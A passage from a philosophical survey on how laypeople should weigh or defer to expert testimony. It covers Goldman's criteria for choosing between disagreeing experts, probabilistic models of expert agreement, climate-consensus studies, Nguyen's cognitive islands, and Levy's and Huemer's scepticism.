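The patient with the missing record is a clear counterexample only to the unrestricted replacement view. Constantin and Grundmann already allow laypeople to use evidence if they have reason to think the expert lacks it. Both sides would tell this patient not to take the drug, and both would tell a driver to accept the word of an inspector who has examined the same crack. They disagree much more when laypeople do not know what the expert has considered.

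Jäger takes an example from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculations, Bocheński decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and gave him a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and took off without answering, and Bocheński followed. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the trainee had good reasons that his instructor had not considered. It suggests at least as strongly that the instructor knew things about the route that were not in the calculations. The trainee could not tell which, so he had to estimate how likely it was that his calculations included something the instructor had not considered.

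Constantin and Grundmann have another way to deal with laypeople who can check a claim for themselves. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and cannot see it. Constantin and Grundmann say that once the layperson has a method at least as good as the astronomer's, the question is outside the astronomer's area of authority, so the layperson is not weighing their own reasons against an authority's. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority over people who looked up and did see the comet. It is simpler to say that what the layperson sees is very strong evidence and outweighs the prediction.

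### Being unsure about the expert

So far the layperson has known exactly how reliable the expert is. In practice they have to judge this too, and Sofia Bokros has built a model around that uncertainty. Jäger quotes Bokros's definition, on which someone is an authority for you about a claim if you judge their expected accuracy on it to be higher than your own would be without their help. If you are certain of this, and have no evidence that they lack, you should adopt their degree of confidence as your own. If you are not certain, you should take an average:

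*your new confidence = c × the expert's confidence + (1 − c) × your earlier confidence*

Here *c* is your probability that the expert is better placed than you to judge. Suppose the inspector is 99 per cent confident that the bridge is safe, and the driver, looking at the crack, would have said 30 per cent. A driver who is 90 per cent sure that the inspector is better placed should end up at about 92 per cent, and one who is 99.9 per cent sure should end up at about 98.9 per cent. The driver's own opinion has no effect only when *c* is 1, and nobody should be that certain about another person. So the weighing view is strictly correct, although with a good inspector the result is almost the same as deferring completely.

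This also weakens Grundmann's toy example against averaging, in which the layperson gave the expert only two-thirds of the weight. A layperson who was 99 per cent sure that the expert was better placed to judge would end up at nearly the expert's own figure of 55 per cent.

The weighing view explains much more naturally than Grundmann's account why a patient should refuse to take 4,000 pills an hour. Suppose the patient thinks beforehand that there is one chance in a million that anyone should take so many. If the doctor is right 99 per cent of the time, the prescription multiplies the odds by 99, which raises the chance to about one in 10,000. The patient should therefore refuse the pills and conclude that the doctor has almost certainly made a mistake. Both conclusions follow from the patient's medical common sense, and the patient doesn't first have to ask what other doctors would prescribe.

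### Do laypeople know how strong their evidence is?

Defenders of replacement can accept this arithmetic and still reply that real people would get it wrong, because laypeople have to estimate for themselves how strongly their evidence favours an answer. Someone who thinks a fact favours "no" by 50 to 1, when it favours "no" by only 2 to 1, will put the probability of "yes" at 28 per cent when it should be about 90 per cent.

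Suppose that a layperson sometimes feels sure of having a fact that the expert has missed and that favours a different answer by 50 to 1. When the fact is as strong as it seems, overruling the expert gives the right answer about 72 per cent of the time, and deferring 28 per cent. When the fact is worthless, overruling is right 5 per cent of the time, and deferring 95 per cent. Overruling is therefore the better policy only if the fact is as strong as it seems on more than two-thirds of these occasions.

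Patients who remember severe reactions to a drug probably meet that standard, but drivers with opinions about bridges probably do not. After heavy rain, a driver might see water pouring from holes in the underside of a bridge and mistake it for a serious leak, when the holes are drains. The driver may well have seen something the inspector did not see that day, but judging what it means takes an engineer. This is the best argument for replacement, but only experiments can settle it, because it is about laypeople's abilities.

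The experiments that Zagzebski cites do not settle whether laypeople should weigh an expert's judgement with their own evidence. As Lackey reports them, people and rats had to predict whether the next light would be green or red. When green came up 75 per cent of the time, rats always chose it and so were right 75 per cent of the time. People chose green on about three-quarters of the trials, which would make them right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that people should always follow an expert, as the rats always chose green. But anyone who weighed the evidence correctly would also always choose green, because the odds favour it by 3 to 1 on every trial.

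The people in these experiments did badly because they failed to act on simple odds, which gives some reason to worry that laypeople would weigh expert advice badly. But they had no adviser and no evidence of their own about the next light. A direct test would give people an adviser with a known record and a separate clue of known strength, then compare their confidence with the probability given by Bayes' rule. If they regularly overrated the clue, they might do better in practice by always deferring, even though weighing is the correct standard.

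Laypeople can often avoid the problem by telling the expert what they know. A patient who mentions the earlier reaction gets a new judgement from someone who understands how much it matters. If the doctor considers it properly and still thinks the drug is safe, the patient has good reason to trust the doctor's judgement again. If the doctor dismisses it without proper consideration, the probability that the drug is safe is still about 28 per cent.

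## The view that laypeople can tell reliable experts by indirect signs

On both the replacement view and the weighing view, laypeople need some idea of how reliable an expert is, especially when experts disagree. Suppose two engineers inspect a town's bridge. Ana tells the council to close it immediately, and Ben says it can safely stay open for ten years. The councillors cannot check the calculations, and they cannot believe both engineers. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem and asks whether laypeople can have good reasons to trust one expert over the other without becoming experts themselves.

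Goldman compares the councillors' position to that of jurors who hear two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The jurors did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. He suggests five kinds of evidence that laypeople might use to assess experts in a similar way: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts who agree with each, other experts' appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

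### Watching the experts argue

Goldman thinks that councillors who watch Ana and Ben debate may learn which of them knows more, even though they cannot check most of what the two say. Suppose Ana has an answer to every piece of evidence Ben offers, and Ben never has an answer to hers. The councillors cannot judge whether Ana's answers are correct, but a good explanation of the pattern is that she knows more about bridges, which would make her conclusion more likely to be right.

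The councillors infer from how well Ana argues that she knows more than Ben, and then infer from her knowledge that she is right about this bridge. The first inference can fail because Ben may know more but argue badly, or because Ana may be bluffing. People who cannot tell a real rebuttal from an empty one may accept any answer that sounds technical. The second can fail because Ana may know more about bridges in general and still have misread one corroded joint.

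Goldman puts much less weight on a polished manner. Quick, smooth replies could mean that Ana has thought about Ben's points before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply smoothly too. Goldman cites Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. In courts where each side hires its own experts, lawyers have a strong reason to choose people who impress jurors, so jurors may see polished witnesses on both sides, whichever side is right.

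Laypeople can notice when someone keeps repeating a claim that an opponent has already answered. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, imagines a critic of evolution who says that there are no fossils of transitional forms between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic just repeats the claim. Laypeople can see that this is not a reply without knowing anything about fossils. But Anderson's test doesn't expose people who answer their opponents badly. The critic could pass it by objecting, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles.

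### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among experts. Established engineers certify a newcomer if they think the newcomer has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that they consider fundamental. The council can therefore infer from Ana's credential that other engineers think she is competent. But a credential is poor evidence of reliability if the people who award it are wrong about their subject, as with a diploma in astrology. How well credentials predict accuracy in real professions is a factual question.

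Laypeople can often discover experts' interests more easily. If Ben works for the firm that collects the bridge's tolls and Ana has no stake, the council has a reason to prefer Ana's word, even if Ben is sincere. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for those sponsored by drug companies. This gap does not prove that the companies' money distorted the results, because companies may choose to pay for analyses of their most promising drugs. But if company-sponsored analyses almost never reach unfavourable conclusions, readers learn little when another one does not.

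Checking for interests that might bias an expert does not help when both experts have them, or when a whole field has the same bias. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because their field competes with others for funding. A layperson who asked a second researcher in that field would hear the same exaggeration.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. A doctor who repeatedly picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is very unlikely to be guessing. But laypeople seldom have the record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Still, a few good records can support trust in many more people, since experts who have proved themselves train others and can say who else is competent.

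### When another expert's agreement adds evidence

If eight other engineers side with Ana and two with Ben, it seems obvious that the council should believe Ana. American courts have relied on a similar idea. Under the governing test from 1923 to 1993, they allowed scientific testimony only if the principle behind it was generally accepted in its field.

Goldman objects that the number of people who agree may be very weak evidence that they are right. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the question by hearing it from the followers, however many there are. The same is true of a rumour when everyone who repeats it got it from the same source.

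He proves the point with the likelihood ratios used earlier for weighing evidence. Let H be the claim, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that another expert believes it too. P(X | H) means the probability of X if H is true. The probability that both experts believe H, if it is true, is the probability that one does multiplied by the probability that the other does as well, given that the first does. The same holds if H is false. Dividing one product by the other gives the likelihood ratio for their agreement:

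*P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]*

The first bracket measures the evidence from one expert alone. The second measures what the other expert's agreement adds, and it is greater than 1 only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose the guru is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If a question starts at even odds and the guru says yes, the odds on yes become 9 to 1. A follower who always agrees with the guru will say yes whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 9 to 1. A follower who repeats only 80 per cent of the guru's opinions also adds nothing if they are equally likely to repeat true and false ones, because 80 divided by 80 is still 1.

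Now suppose the council sends samples of the bridge's steel to a laboratory to find out whether it becomes brittle in cold weather. The laboratory is also right 90 per cent of the time, and it reports that the steel does. Another equally accurate laboratory runs a separate experiment and gets the same result. If the steel becomes brittle, the chance that the second laboratory agrees is 90 per cent. If it doesn't, the second laboratory agrees only if it makes its own mistake, which has a 10 per cent chance. The second bracket is therefore 9, and the odds rise to 81 to 1.

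Real laboratories are rarely so independent. If two of them share a supplier whose faulty samples can mislead both, the chance that the second repeats the first one's mistake might be 50 per cent instead of 10.

| Who agrees with the first source | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | – | – | 9 to 1 | 90% |
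| A follower who always agrees | 100% | 100% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| A follower who agrees 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| A laboratory that shares a supplier with the first | 90% | 50% | 16.2 to 1 | 94% |
| A laboratory that runs a separate experiment | 90% | 10% | 81 to 1 | 99% |

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If the guru and a thousand followers said the steel was sound, and the two separate laboratories said it was brittle, the odds would still be 9 to 1 that it was brittle. Similarly, Goldman thinks creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them, because he assumes that creationists rely more on their leaders' opinions.

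Experts' agreement can count as evidence even if they have discussed the question with each other. Someone who agrees with Ana only after testing her reasons against objections she never considered could have caught a mistake of hers. But laypeople should not assume that this has happened. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. The council can reduce this uncertainty by hiring another engineer to inspect the bridge before seeing Ana's report.

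Even people who have never met can be dependent on each other if they use the same method. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines that Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn thinks a chicken is female and the millions think it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because once one person has applied the strut method, the answers of the others who use it are predictable.

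### Followers who choose well

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that an opinion adds no evidence if it depends completely on someone else's, and argues that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecast. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record all accept the forecast that tomorrow will be cold, their agreement seems to be a further reason to expect cold. Although they are only repeating the forecast, they may be good at choosing meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology.

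Coady is right about this case, but Goldman's formula can handle it if the probabilities include the layperson's doubts about the forecaster. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Before hearing the forecast, you think there is a 50 per cent chance of cold weather. When the forecaster predicts cold, the probability rises to 70 per cent. You then learn that a neighbour believes the forecast. This neighbour accepts 80 per cent of what good forecasters say and 20 per cent of what guessers say, without checking any individual forecast. The neighbour's trust is therefore evidence that the forecaster is good, and it raises the probability of cold to 82 per cent.

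The neighbour is more likely to agree when the forecast is true, because true forecasts come more often from good forecasters, so the neighbour's agreement does meet Goldman's condition. The followers in Goldman's guru example are different because they would believe the guru however bad the guru was.

If more neighbours each judged the forecaster separately and accepted the forecast, the probability that the forecast is right would approach 90 per cent but never pass it, because even a forecaster known to be good is wrong one time in ten. Another forecaster who reached the same conclusion from separate data could raise it above 90 per cent. If the neighbours only copied one another's trust in the forecaster, together they would add no more than one neighbour does.

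Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for the claim that humans are warming the planet, they would be good judges of which colleagues to rely on, so their agreement would still be a reason to believe the claim. But it would be a weaker reason than agreement based on separate research, because a mistake by those few colleagues could mislead everyone else.

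### Anderson's criteria

Anderson turns evidence of this sort into a checklist for people with only a high-school education and web access. They can judge a speaker's expertise on a scale that rises from laypeople to people with science degrees, scientists from other fields, researchers who publish in the field, researchers whose work other experts use, and finally the field's leaders. The weight a speaker deserves rises especially steeply over the last three levels.

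Signs of dishonesty or irresponsibility can lower the weight that laypeople give a speaker's testimony. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data and misleading statistics. Speakers are irresponsible if they avoid peer review, repeat refuted claims without answering the refutations, or promote theories that the public already knows to be baseless.

Finally, laypeople should find out whether trustworthy experts agree, using reviews of the published research, surveys of experts and statements from bodies such as national academies of science. If there is a consensus, they should accept it even if a handful of experts dissent. If there isn't one yet, Anderson advises them to suspend judgement. This advice is little help to the council, which has to either open or close its bridge and will find no published literature about the bridge.

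Anderson tried out the criteria on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple Google search and pages prominently linked from them. From Wikipedia alone, she learned that 32 national science academies endorsed the claim that humans are causing global warming, and that no scientific body of national or international standing rejected it.

Anderson also found a case in which people had imitated the signs of expertise. The Oregon Petition, which rejected the consensus, claimed 31,072 signatures in 2008, but only about 1,400 of the signatories claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those and found one active climate researcher. The petition had circulated with a report laid out to look like an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a false volume number and publication date. A layperson who looked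 only at the number of signatures or the report's layout would have been fooled, but Anderson learned these facts by reading only a little further.

Citation counts help to place a researcher near the top of her scale, but they partly measure publicity. The Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, notes research finding that after the *New York Times* covers a study, other scientists cite it more often than studies of equal quality that the newspaper did not cover.

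### What the studies of climate consensus measured

Researchers have measured agreement on climate change by surveying scientists and by counting papers. Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman surveyed Earth scientists in 2009, and Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* summarises their results. Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey in *Consensus revisited* (2021), inviting 10,929 geoscientists and receiving 2,780 replies. They also checked how much the self-described climate experts had published on the subject.

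In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021), Lynas, Houlton and Perry randomly sampled 3,000 abstracts from 88,125 papers published since 2012. They excluded 282 that were not about climate science and rated the other 2,718 without seeing who wrote them. Four rejected the view that humans are causing global warming.

| What the researchers counted | Agreement |
|---|---|
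| Earth scientists, 2009 | 80% |
| Climate scientists who were actively publishing, 2009 | 97.4% |
| 153 confirmed climate experts, 2021 | 98.7% |
| Confirmed experts with at least 20 climate papers from 2015 to 2019 | 100% |
| Abstracts that took a position | 99.53% |
| All climate-related abstracts, counting silence as agreement | 99.85% |

The surveys support Anderson's scale, since agreement rises with expertise. But Myers and colleagues heard back from only a quarter of the scientists they invited, so their survey would overstate agreement if doubters were less willing to reply. Counting abstracts avoids this problem, but raters must decide what an author implies. The two methods could easily err in different ways, so together they are much better evidence of a consensus than either alone.

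The highest figure comes from Lynas and colleagues, who counted 1,869 of their 2,718 abstracts as agreeing even though these took no position on the cause of warming. They argue that scientists who doubted human-caused warming would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of its effects without raising the question, just as geologists rarely say that they accept plate tectonics. This is plausible, and leaving those abstracts out would hardly change the result, since 845 of the 849 that took a position agreed.

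A larger problem is that these percentages show how many scientists agree, not how many separate reasons they have. Lynas and colleagues counted an abstract as agreeing if it said, for example, that storing carbon in soil is important for mitigating climate change. A soil scientist would probably write that whether the consensus was right or wrong, so by Goldman's test the sentence adds almost no evidence that humans are warming the planet.

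Anderson describes research that adds much more evidence. In 1998, Michael Mann and colleagues published a reconstruction of past temperatures that showed an unprecedented recent rise. After critics attacked it, the US National Academy of Sciences found errors in the work but confirmed its substance. One of the original researchers corrected the errors and found the same pattern with better data, and other scientists found it using different methods. Any of these checks could have contradicted the original result.

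### When a unanimous report misleads

Committees of experts often publish a single agreed report, partly because governments take more notice of one. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that this can pressure members to go along with other members' views.

Suppose a committee has five experts, each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they decide separately, a unanimous yes is 1,024 times (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4) as likely when the right answer is yes as when it is no. If the chair decides and the other four go along, a unanimous yes is only four times as likely. Readers who see only the report cannot tell how the committee reached its answer. They could tell more if committees also published what each member thought before the discussion.

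The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide more autonomously. Wright shows that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption, so it would be wrong to conclude that experts should never influence each other. Experts who influence one another agree more often. Dellsén assumed that they do not agree more often on truths, so all their extra agreement had to be on falsehoods. If he had assumed instead that they do not agree more often on falsehoods, he would have reached the opposite result with the same mathematics.

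How the experts influence each other matters. If Jill gives Iris an argument and Iris examines it critically, the two may rule out a mistake that neither could have alone. If Iris simply takes Jill's word, the committee loses whatever Iris might have noticed. Wright adds that experts also need different skills and knowledge, because asking ten identical experts is like checking the same evidence ten times.

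### Can laypeople apply the criteria?

Anderson says that her criteria are easy to apply, but her evidence is her own web search. As a professional philosopher who had just written a list of criteria, she is not a typical layperson. Her search shows that the information was available, but it doesn't show that most people would find it and weigh it sensibly.

Opinion polls suggest that many people did not recognise the scientific consensus on climate change. Anderson cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who believed that most scientists think global warming is occurring fell from 65 per cent in 2006 to 50 per cent in 2010. Lynas and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew survey in which only 27 per cent of American adults thought that almost all scientists agreed that human activity was causing climate change. Anderson replies that people can judge which experts are reliable but often don't,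 because few look things up and the news can mislead them. In one analysis she cites, nearly 60 per cent of climate articles in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether climate change was happening or what caused it, compared with 9 per cent of those in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland.

Anderson also reports an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues that is more troubling for her view. They showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors, and varied whether each author said that global warming was a high or a low risk. They then asked whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

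| Participants' values | Said yes when the author called the risk high | Said yes when the author called the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 23% | 86% |

It can be rational to doubt an expert because of what the expert says, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But most people have little evidence about the climate apart from what others have told them. The participants seem to have used their values to decide who was an expert, and values are a poor guide to expertise.

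However, the experiment tested only part of Anderson's method, because participants saw one author at a time and did not learn how many other scientists agreed. A better test would give laypeople an hour on the web to choose between two experts who disagree about a question whose answer specialists already know, and count how often they chose the right one. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) reports that nobody had yet given a systematic empirical account of how laypeople choose which experts to trust.

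Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of how people judge messages in general. People are more likely to believe someone who has better access to the relevant information, has been right before, has the majority's support or has a reason to be careful. These cues closely resemble Goldman's kinds of evidence, so laypeople would not have to do anything unnatural to follow his advice. But Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also find that people systematically depart from this pattern, often along social or cultural lines. Some philosophers, including Watson (2025) in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argue that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts at all.

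## The view that laypeople cannot reliably identify experts

Suppose a patient with a tumour must choose a treatment this week, and one specialist recommends an operation while another recommends drugs. Sceptics think criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's give the patient no dependable way to tell which specialist is right. They don't conclude that the patient should ignore doctors. John Hardwig, the philosopher whom Goldman was answering, thought rational people defer to experts even more than they like to admit.

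### Trusting without the expert's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them. He may also be unable to understand the evidence in some cases. He struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, and suspects that he could never follow the case for relativity, however long he studied.

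Hardwig still thinks these beliefs can be rational if the person who holds them has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for them. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, because each would hold a smaller share of the evidence. People can stop depending on a few experts by studying hard, but someone who tried to do without experts altogether would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

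Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If it is irrational to believe what you cannot check, then most of these physicists were irrational to believe their own results.

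Hardwig is much less hopeful about checking experts. He thinks a patient who asks the right questions might catch a few obvious quacks, but would generally need a doctor's knowledge to confirm a suspicion of incompetence. The patient can ask other doctors who the best specialist is, but is then relying on more experts. Patients can also raise objections, but only someone with the specialist's training can judge their merit. So a patient may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems convincing, which is close to the replacement view.

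He does allow laypeople to reject an expert who is lying or biased. These grounds for rejection matter more to laypeople than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the arguments and will discover the bias.

### Is the trust blind?

Goldman notes that Hardwig's 1991 paper first calls a layperson's trust "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualification. If the trust is completely blind, it seems the patient cannot be justified in trusting either specialist.

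Goldman replies that laypeople can have reasons to think an expert's reasons are good. This is closer to Hardwig's 1985 position than it looks, since Hardwig also required such reasons. But Hardwig denied that they are evidence for the claim itself, because the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson discovers that an expert has evidence for it. Hardwig is right that the discovery adds nothing to the total evidence people have, but it does strengthen the layperson's own evidence.

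Goldman and Hardwig disagree about whether laypeople can choose between experts. Goldman claims only that laypeople can sometimes have reasons to prefer one expert, not that such reasons are easy to get. Tyler Burge, Richard Foley and other philosophers hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have reason not to. Goldman points out that this does not help when two experts contradict each other.

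Goldman also suggests that children learn early that speakers usually know what they are talking about, because a child can see that someone describing a cat is looking at it. A patient has no similar way to check that a specialist knows whether a tumour will respond to a drug. Everyday experience therefore gives people good grounds for trusting ordinary reports, but much weaker grounds for trusting one specialist over another.

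### Fields where it takes an expert to find one

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, argues that identifying experts is hardest in fields that have no test an outsider can use. Motorists can tell whether a mechanic has got the car to start. Laypeople cannot check an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they know that planes rarely crash. Particle physics has no such test of its own, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work.

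Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can use and no link to a field that has one. The most likely examples are morality and the arts. A morally good recommendation does not look good to an immoral person, and no other field depends on the judgements of jazz critics.

On an island, people have to assess experts using their own judgement about the subject, so their mistakes affect whom they trust. Suppose Tom is right about most moral questions but thinks lying for personal gain is slightly less serious than it is.

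1. Tom considers two advisers, who agree with him and with each other about almost everything. One condemns small lies told for gain, and the other excuses them.
2. He has only his own moral sense to judge them by, so the adviser who excuses the lies seems wiser.
3. He asks this adviser about a bigger lie. The adviser excuses that too, and Tom accepts the answer because the adviser has, as far as he can tell, always been right.
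4. Tom now has a lower standard of honesty. He uses it to choose his next adviser, who excuses even more.

Each adviser's agreement also makes Tom more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that people can fall into one without being lazy or closed-minded. Tom sought advice and checked his advisers as well as he could. A motorist who chose a bad mechanic for similar reasons could discover the mistake when the car still didn't start.

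Nguyen thinks that choosing experts in this way improves people's beliefs if their judgement is more often right than wrong, and otherwise makes them worse. A small difference at the start can have a large effect. Suppose two schools of moral thought give opposite answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, with one school right on 90 of them and the other on 10. Beginners join whichever school agrees with more of their own answers, then adopt all of its answers. If their mistakes are unrelated to the schools' mistakes, typical results are as follows:

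| Beginner's right answers at first | Agreements with the better school | Agreements with the worse school | Right answers after joining a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 54 | 46 | 90 |
| 45 | 46 | 54 | 10 |

Being right about most things is not always enough for a layperson to identify the expert. Tom was right about most things, but his one mistake was about the question on which his advisers disagreed.

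Nguyen rejects the more extreme view, which he attributes to Michael Cholbi, that moral experts are useless because only non-experts need them and non-experts cannot recognise them. Most people have some moral understanding and can use it to find someone with more. If a teacher keeps offering arguments that you come to see are better than yours, you have reason to think the teacher knows more than you. But this method does not help people whose judgement is badly wrong, and it cannot settle public disputes, because people who start with different values will choose different experts.

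He finds no easy remedy. One proposal is that people should listen to everyone instead of choosing whom to trust. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this led to true beliefs only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread, whether or not they were true.

### Extending trust instead of testing it

Anyone can see whether a patient recovers, but recovery may not show that the treatment was the right one. A patient who recovers after an operation cannot tell whether drugs would have worked. Levy makes a similar point about cars. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic is good at fitting them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. To find out, a motorist would have to compare many drivers assigned to mechanics at random.

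Levy argues that laypeople face this sort of difficulty with all of Goldman's kinds of evidence. Agreement among experts counts for more if they are suitably independent, but scientists have to rely on one another, and only people who know a field can judge how much reliance is too much. Interests are hard to assess too. The tobacco industry paid for research into genuine but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and it takes expertise to see why that money was corrupting when government research grants are not. People on both sides of a dispute often have strong credentials. Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of campaigners who spread doubt about established science.

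Even experts can struggle to agree on a track record. For example, researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but other evidence suggests that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. Levy adds that disputes tend not to last when laypeople can easily assess the track record. Track records therefore don't help laypeople with most of the disputes that remain.

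Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts judge questions outside their own field, as when a physicist tries to settle a dispute in virology. Levy thinks that laypeople who choose between rival virologists do much the same thing with less training, and that their conclusions are therefore at least as unreliable.

According to Levy, people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts national academies will trust the scientists they endorse, and someone who trusts a television channel will trust the experts it invites. Both may respond sensibly to credentials, yet one may still be badly misled. Anderson's research on the Oregon Petition fits this description because she relied on *Scientific American*'s check of the signatures, which would not have persuaded a reader who thought the magazine was part of a conspiracy.

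Levy's argument is convincing for long public disputes in which one side works hard to imitate expertise. It is weaker for the patient, because nobody has spent money on making the wrong specialist look right. It also overlooks that people trust many sources, which sometimes conflict. Someone who distrusts climate scientists but trusts a particular newspaper may change their mind when the newspaper reports that a petition's signatories are not what they seem. In this case the criteria still extend trust, but they also correct a mistake.

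Levy recommends that philosophers stop trying to solve the problem of choosing between experts and instead help to improve the environment in which people choose. Governments, trade associations and stock exchanges found ways to vouch for goods and credit when towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers. Levy wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are easier to notice than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-supported claims. But somebody would have to decide which sources are reliable, and the public would have to trust whoever decided. Levy acknowledges the danger of giving governments or companies this power.

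### When thinking for yourself works better

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three policies for an ordinary person who wants the truth about a public controversy: adopting the view of most experts, suspending judgement, and personally assessing the arguments without giving any weight to who made them. He calls the third policy critical thinking and thinks it is usually the worst of the three, although teachers usually recommend it.

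Given a choice between two measuring devices, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, you would use the more accurate one. Huemer thinks the same rule applies when the less accurate device is your own judgement. When experts agree, he argues, much as Grundmann does, that thinking the question through yourself either makes no difference or probably leads to a mistake. When they disagree, he recommends suspending judgement, because people with more knowledge and time have already failed to settle the question.

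Huemer also asks whether you would accept a theory in moral philosophy because an average student had studied it carefully and found it convincing. Most people would not. If the student's study is not reliable enough to convince anyone else, it is hard to see why it should convince the student.

One compromise is to weigh your own assessment along with the experts' opinions. Huemer replies that your own assessment should count for very little, and that people are likely to give theirs too much weight. Defenders of the replacement view have the same worry about human error.

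He makes two exceptions. People may have to think for themselves about personal decisions that no expert has studied. They may also do better than the experts if the experts have not seriously tried to assess the arguments, or if something makes the experts worse at assessing them than ordinary people are. Expert bias alone does not establish this second exception, because ordinary people are biased too.

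Huemer's argument does not answer Levy, because Huemer assumes that laypeople already know who the experts are. His advice for divided experts is also less well supported than his advice for united ones. If experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, and following one at random is no better than tossing a coin. A layperson who was right about such questions 60 per cent of the time would do better. Huemer thinks such accuracy is unlikely, because a question that divides experts is probably hard for everyone.

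### What the patient should do this week

The patient can suspend judgement about which treatment is better, but cannot put off the choice, because doing nothing also has consequences. Hardwig says that people who cannot suspend belief when experts are divided must decide on "some admittedly nonrational basis". This is too pessimistic about decisions, which can be rational even when the patient has no idea which experts are right.

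Suppose both specialists agree on how much time the patient would lose from each mistake. If the patient takes drugs when the operation was the better choice, they lose two months before switching. If they have the operation when drugs would have been enough, they lose a year recovering. When each specialist is equally likely to be right, the patient loses an average of one month by choosing drugs (half of two) and six months by choosing the operation (half of twelve). The patient should therefore start with the drugs unless they are more than about 86 per cent sure that the operation is better.

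Trusting institutions is also practical. The patient can ask whether a published guideline covers the case or whether the hospital has a panel that reviews difficult cases. Levy's reforms would come too late for this patient, so this approach works only if the patient already trusts good institutions. A patient who trusts a clinic that sells a worthless cure will probably go to that clinic for advice.

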